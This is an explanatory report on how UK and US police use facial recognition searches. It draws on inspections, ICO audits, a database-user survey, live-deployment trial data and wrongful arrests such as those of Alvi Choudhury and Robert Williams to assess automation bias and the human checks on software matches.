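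The College of Policing suggests building reminders into the software, for example a disclaimer that an AI system's answer may be unreliable or incomplete. But if the same disclaimer appears beside every answer, it cannot help users tell good answers from bad ones, and they will probably stop reading it. A warning that appeared only for searches known to produce more errors, such as those using blurred probe images, would give operators a reason to treat those results differently.

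None of the published programmes mentions failure-exposure training. Police would need searches with known answers to run it, which real cases seldom provide. The National Physical Laboratory's test images might be suitable, if the volunteers agreed to this use. The laboratory knew who was in each probe image and whether the collection held another photograph of that person, so a trainer could tell operators straight away whether they had accepted a stranger or rejected the right face.

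## What inspections, surveys and wrongful arrests show

No published study appears to have measured how police staff judge face matches before and after training. Evidence about their daily work comes from inspectors, regulators, observers, a staff survey and wrongful arrests. These sources cover real policing, which experiments seldom do, but they rarely include the correct answer for every search, so they are better evidence of where checks fail than of how often.

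### The inspection of retrospective searches

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned the police inspectorate to review how forces use retrospective facial recognition. The government also wanted to know whether the demographic bias in the PND algorithm had affected anyone, and Jones told Parliament that the Forensic Science Regulator would help find out. In March and April 2026 inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces: British Transport Police, the Metropolitan Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. Their report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, came out in November 2026.

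Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on facial recognition, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. This is the most direct official evidence of over-reliance in British face searches. It can't be turned into a rate, because forces often kept too little information to know how well they used the searches. That may also be why the inspectors could not be certain whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Big Brother Watch objects that without records, nobody can later say why someone became a suspect.

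Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, while less experienced ones often did not. Biometric Update reports that the less experienced were also more likely to request searches, so matches tend to go to the investigators least likely to know they need corroboration. Newer investigators may recognize fewer local offenders by sight, which would give them more reason to request a search and less knowledge to help them spot a wrong result.

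Part of this problem is ignorance rather than automation bias. A short lesson could teach investigators the rule that a match is not evidence, but those who know the rule and still skip the phone records need something else, such as practice, more time or a supervisor who asks about the records. The inspectors reported that some investigators did not know the rule and that investigators did not always corroborate matches before acting. A trainer would want to know how many of those who acted without corroboration also did not know the rule.

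Forces also have to audit 1% of their face search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which LBC quotes from the inspection, account for all 43 forces in England and Wales:

| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the PND | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
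| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 forces could show that they had done the required audit. Some of the 22 may have done it but not reported it properly.

Even a complete 1% audit would miss a lot in a small force. Several forces made fewer than a thousand requests in the year to March 2026, so 1% is ten files at most. If one search in 20 had gone wrong, ten files picked at random would include none of the faulty searches about 60% of the time. Auditing every search that led to an arrest would focus the work on the cases where mistakes do most harm.

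The inspectorate made 16 recommendations. By 30 June 2027, the College of Policing should review the training and continuing development of PND users and add guidance to the investigators' programmes, and every force should have a policy on face searches. The council has until the end of 2027 to set out what data forces must collect about their searches. This order is unfortunate, because forces may change their training before they have the data to judge whether the changes helped. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the PND for the council, replied that work to strengthen training and performance monitoring had already begun.

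Police are making more facial recognition searches, partly because the inspectorate encouraged them to. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate had earlier recommended that forces use the technology more, and that the council welcomed the advice. Annual requests have since risen from around 250,000 to more than 300,000. The recommendation was reasonable, since crimes can go unsolved if the tool isn't used, but the inspectorate made it before most forces could show that they were checking the results.

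### What database users remember and know

The Home Office published a survey of PND users at the same time as the inspection. Nearly two-thirds of the 779 respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update also reports that roughly a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

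PND users are supposed to have passed the College's course, so a complete lack of training cannot explain these answers. The College's outlines set no date for retraining, and people may have forgotten what they learned. Operators may also have little use for the legal distinction, because the investigator decides whether to make an arrest. They still need to understand it if an inexperienced investigator would ask them for advice.

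Some respondents who recalled no training may have clicked through an online module and forgotten it. But training that people forget within a year is unlikely to affect how they treat a match. If police reissued their guidance on manual checks during the year the survey covered, most of these users either missed it or did not think of it as training.

The respondents were also volunteers and made up 13% of eligible users. With 779 answers, chance would move the two-thirds figure by only about three percentage points either way, but differences in who chose to answer could move it much further. The table shows what the true figures would be if one kind of user had been twice as likely as the other to reply.

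| Survey answer | Share of respondents | True share if these users were half as likely to reply | True share if they were twice as likely to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled no training in the past year | about 65% | 79% | 48% |
| Wrong or unsure about the status of a match | about 33% | 50% | 20% |

The choice of who answered could have biased the survey in either direction. Users interested in facial recognition might be both keener to answer and better informed, which would make the results too favourable, while users annoyed about a lack of training might answer to complain. Yet even the lowest figure for misunderstanding, 20%, would mean about 1,200 of the roughly 6,000 eligible users. The survey is good enough to show that misunderstanding is common, but it would be a poor baseline for measuring an improvement of a few percentage points.

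It also tested knowledge rather than behaviour. An operator can answer a question about evidence correctly and still accept the top-ranked face from a search on a blurred image. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could fail but still followed its wrong instructions.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

Auditors from the data protection regulator, the ICO, examined policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They began with South Wales and Gwent in 2025, where they made six medium-priority and four low-priority recommendations on retrospective searches, according to Computer Weekly. Audits of Essex and Leicestershire followed, and the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that these identified opportunities to strengthen staff training. The regulator also wanted every force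 to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes.

By August 2026, when the ICO published its audits of the West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester police forces, it had made 107 recommendations. Forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented lawful basis for what they did, but compliance was inconsistent.

Greater Manchester Police was rated "limited" for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the PND and had not defined staff roles. The force ran more PND face searches in 2023–24 than either Police Scotland or South Wales Police, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's figures. Without written roles, its operators and investigators can more easily leave the checking to each other.

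The Metropolitan Police, the heaviest user of PND face search in the 2023–24 figures, came last. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that in November 2026 the regulator made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches, three of them urgent and 11 high priority. It made 11 on live facial recognition, none urgent. The force did not refresh its training for live deployments and kept no official record of who had completed it, so its managers could not have compared trained with untrained staff.

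The auditors also learned that Metropolitan Police staff search the PND only when the force's own system, Reveal, finds no match. This is a sensible precaution against an omission error, but it makes the second search riskier than the first. Suppose that 50 of every 100 offenders have a photograph in the PND, and that Reveal has already found 35 of those 50. Of the 65 offenders who remain, only 15 (23%) are in the PND. With the error rates that the National Physical Laboratory measured at a threshold of 0.80, the share of top faces that are wrong would rise from about 3% to about 8%, so an operator who trusted both systems equally would trust the second too much. Biometric Update reports that this two-stage process lacks documentation.

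Despite the urgent recommendations, the regulator gave the Metropolitan Police an overall rating of "reasonable" for both technologies. The rating concerns compliance with data protection law, and none of the auditors' methods measured how often staff were right. A force with lawful searches and good records could therefore get this rating even if its operators accepted every face that looked plausible.

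### Raising and lowering the threshold

The clearest example of police relying on human checkers is the November 2024 decision on the PND threshold. Ministers had learned of the algorithm's demographic bias in October, according to Jones. In November, the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables that it had raised the threshold, then lowered it again later that month because forces were losing leads. The ICO heard about the bias only a year later, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

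Wilding and Boffey's article on the forces' lobbying cites council documents in which the stricter setting cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At the 2024 rate of about 21,000 searches a month, that would reduce the number of candidate lists for operators to judge from roughly 11,800 a month to 2,950.

Whether the reversal was wise depends on what was in the other 8,850 lists. Some would have included the right person, in a photograph poor enough to score below the stricter threshold, and forces had good reason to want those lists back. Others would have contained only lookalikes, and these would have come disproportionately from searches for people in the groups on which the algorithm does worst. The two percentages don't show how many lists were of each kind. The laboratory's tests don't help much either, because they used sharp photographs, and with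 those the right person rarely dropped off the list when the threshold rose.

By lowering the threshold, the council left operators to reject faces that the software had briefly been rejecting for them. They would have had to do this four times as often, and with particular care for women, young people and ethnic minorities. The change might be reasonable if operators are good at telling lookalikes apart. However, the passport officers tested by White and colleagues, who did similar work every day, judged about half their lists wrongly. The council would have needed a comparable error rate for PND operators to know how much harm the lower setting would do. The inspectors later found that forces could not clearly show that the searches had improved performance.

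### Officers at live deployments

Researchers have watched officers respond to live facial recognition, which they can't easily do with searches spread across hundreds of offices. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments in 2018 and 2019. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) tracks 42 alerts from the software and how officers on the street responded to them.

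| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

Officers rejected more than a third of the alerts, so they did not simply obey the software, but nearly two-thirds of the people they stopped had been misidentified. Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as grounds for a stop unless they saw a reason not to. Under national policy, by contrast, officers are expected to decide first whether an alert is reasonable and only then whether to engage with the person, according to an official account published by the UK Parliament.

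A stop is also a way of checking, since an officer can ask for identification. On that view, some of the 14 mistaken stops were verification rather than automation bias. But an innocent person who is stopped bears the embarrassment and fear. An officer who considers only the police time a stop takes will stop people on weaker grounds than one who also considers these harms.

In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (2021), Fussey, Bethan Davies and Martin Innes draw on the London trials and similar ones in South Wales to argue that officers' discretion and the technology shape each other. Officers decide what to do with an alert, but the alert has already singled out a face and given them a reason to be suspicious. This would make their second look at the person less independent than it seems.

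The software has improved greatly since then. The Metropolitan Police's system made eight false identifications among about three million passers-by, four of which led to a police check, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon scanned 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, with one false alert and no wrongful arrests.

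Officers showed no such improvement in rejecting false alerts. If all 16 alerts they rejected in the early trials were false, they acted on 14 of about 30 false alerts, or just under half. The later figure, four out of eight, is about the same proportion. The comparison is rough, because eight cases are very few and nobody confirmed that the 16 rejected alerts were wrong. Still, it suggests that mistaken stops fell mostly because of better software and stricter settings, rather than because officers became more sceptical.

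Users also learn to stop doubting a system that is nearly always right, as Parasuraman and Manzey's model predicts. One of the people misidentified was Shaun Thompson, a community worker against knife crime, whom police detained in 2024. He told the BBC that officers asked for his fingerprints and let him go after about 20 minutes, once he had given them a copy of his passport. If that is accurate, the officers turned what should have been a quick check into an effort to prove the alert right. In April 2026 the High Court rejected a human rights challenge brought by Thompson and Big Brother Watch. The court ruled on whether the force could lawfully scan faces in public and did not decide how well officers weigh alerts.

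### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Alvi Choudhury, 26, lived in Southampton. *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See* (2026), a post on the solicitor Iain Gould's blog, explains that police had photographed him after an earlier arrest that led to no charge, and that the picture stayed in the national collection. Custody photographs can remain there indefinitely, whereas a 2012 law strictly regulates DNA and fingerprints.

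Thames Valley Police later investigated a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles from Choudhury's home. The force's facial recognition search matched CCTV footage of the suspect to the old photograph. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) recounts that police arrested Choudhury at home, though he said he had never visited Milton Keynes. They held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch.

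The software returned a lookalike. Under the normal procedure, an operator and an investigator should both have compared the faces before the arrest. If they did, both wrongly judged that the faces matched. That error could be due to automation bias, but it could equally be due to the difficulty of matching strangers' faces, which many people do badly even without a computer.

The distance should have prompted more doubt. A national search draws lookalikes from the whole country, while most burglars probably live fairly near the homes they break into. Suppose that 90% of confirmed matches are right, and that 5% of real burglars and 70% of lookalikes live 100 miles or more from the scene. For a suspect who lives that far away, the chance that the match is right falls from 90% to 39%. These figures are invented, but similar ones would also lower the chance. An investigator could learn in a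 few minutes to use a suspect's address this way, and the software did not use the address to choose the face.

Whether the arrest was a case of automation bias depends on what the investigator did with such information. An investigator who never looked for evidence of where Choudhury was on the day of the burglary would have shown Jovchevski and colleagues' weak form of the bias, but one who looked, found nothing either way and relied on comparing the two faces would instead have made a face-matching error.

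### American police records and the arrest of Robert Williams

For *Arrested by AI*, published in the Washington Post in January 2025, Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer examined records from 23 police departments that had kept detailed accounts of their facial recognition searches. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

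Wording like that is better evidence of automation bias than the arrests are. Face search software gives a similarity score, and no score means certainty, so the officer who wrote the report credited the system with a certainty it never provided. The figure of 15 departments is harder to interpret. The reporters could study only departments whose records they obtained, so 15 out of 23 is not a national rate, and many of the people arrested may have been guilty. The review shows that departments often omitted corroboration, which makes wrongful arrests more likely, but it doesn't show how many occurred. The reporters counted eight known wrongful arrests across the country and concluded that basic police work, such as checking an alibi, would have cleared most of those people before they were arrested.

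Robert Williams's case was the first of these to become widely known. Kashmir Hill described it in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, a 2020 article in the New York Times. The case began in October 2018, when a man stole five watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. A security camera recorded him, and a theft-prevention contractor for the shop sent the video to the police.

In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a search with a still from the video. The software's results included Williams's driving licence photograph, and the examiner sent it to Detroit as a lead. The accompanying document carried a warning in bold capitals that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

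Detroit police then looked for corroboration. They put Williams's licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to the contractor, who picked him. But she had not seen the theft, only the same video the examiner had used, so her choice added no independent evidence.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his house in front of his wife and daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that it was someone else. One of them said the computer must have got it wrong. Williams later found a video he had posted from his car at about the time of the theft. It could have served as an alibi, but no one had asked him for one.

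### Separating automation bias from other causes

The software made the first mistake in the Williams case, but such software produces a list of similar faces, and the examiner chose which of them to pass on. Time pressure explains little, because ten months passed between the search and the arrest, long enough to ask Williams where he had been. However, a detective with a heavy caseload may have spent very few hours of that time on five stolen watches.

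Poor investigation explains much of the Williams arrest. Showing a line-up to someone who had not witnessed the crime would have been bad practice whatever had led the police to him. The arrest shows automation bias only if the detectives would have been more careful with the same lead from another source, such as a caller who said the man in the video looked like Williams. If they would have treated the caller's tip the same way, they were poor at testing leads in general. This is a serious possibility, because Kahn and colleagues' cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an AI.

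The detective's remark suggests the opposite, since it blames the computer for an identification that a person had confirmed. The written warning also had no apparent effect. A reader inclined to believe the match could think that the line-up was the further work the warning required.

If detectives trust computers too much, they need training that shows them face searches failing. If they do not recognize when two pieces of evidence have the same origin, they need practice in tracing where each piece came from, which would also help with anonymous tips and unreliable witnesses. Both lessons would have helped an investigator in the Williams case, but only the second would have shown that the line-up was worthless.

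Known wrongful arrests are also an unrepresentative sample. They come to light when the person arrested can prove their innocence and is willing to speak publicly. The news seldom covers cases in which an operator or detective caught a wrong match, or in which someone accepted a caution or conviction because the match seemed impossible to dispute. Big Brother Watch mentions a roofer in Harlesden, London, who was misidentified and whose case reached court.

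### The police case for manual safeguards

Police and ministers reply that no machine decides whom to arrest. In its *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, the Home Office points to the two human checks, by the operator and then the investigator. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Metropolitan Police, told the New Statesman that the force's live deployments have "robust protections". Computer Weekly quotes a police statement that the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales.

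The design is sound if the checks are independent. Imagine 1,000 searches in which the top face belongs to a stranger. If the operator wrongly confirms 30% of them, 300 false matches go to investigators. An investigator who compared the photographs afresh and wrongly accepted 20% of those matches would leave 60. Looking for an alibi or phone data might rule out 90% of the remainder, leaving six. An investigator who assumed the operator was right and treated the match as evidence would leave all 300.

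The inspection suggests that real practice lies between six and 300 and varies with the investigator's experience. It also suggests that corroboration, the last safeguard, is the least reliable, although it is the only one that uses information beyond the two photographs. The survey gives some reason to doubt the first safeguard as well, since many people who can run searches are unsure how strong a match is as evidence.

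Only a few wrongful arrests are known in Britain, where police make more than 300,000 search requests a year. This is some evidence that investigators do not routinely arrest people on a match alone, since more victims would probably have come forward if they did. But most requests never lead to an arrest, so comparing wrongful arrests with total searches makes errors look rarer than they are. A better measure would be the share of arrests following a match in which police had the wrong person, but forces do not collect the data to calculate it.

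Any such figure would need to be compared with the alternatives, because people also misidentify suspects without a computer's help. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded a unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, obtained figures on the force's unidentified images for the year to March 2025. Of the 10,431 images the force identified, software accounted for 2,126 and people for the rest, about 80%. Neville argues that the force should therefore spend more on staff. The figures do not include how many identifications of either kind were wrong, so they cannot show whether an officer who recognizes a face is more reliable than an operator who confirms a software match.

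Police forces could answer that question by keeping better records. Inspectors singled out FaceReveal, the software that West Yorkshire Police uses to manage and analyse its face searches. A force with software like this could record who confirmed each match, what the investigator checked before acting, and whether the match was correct.
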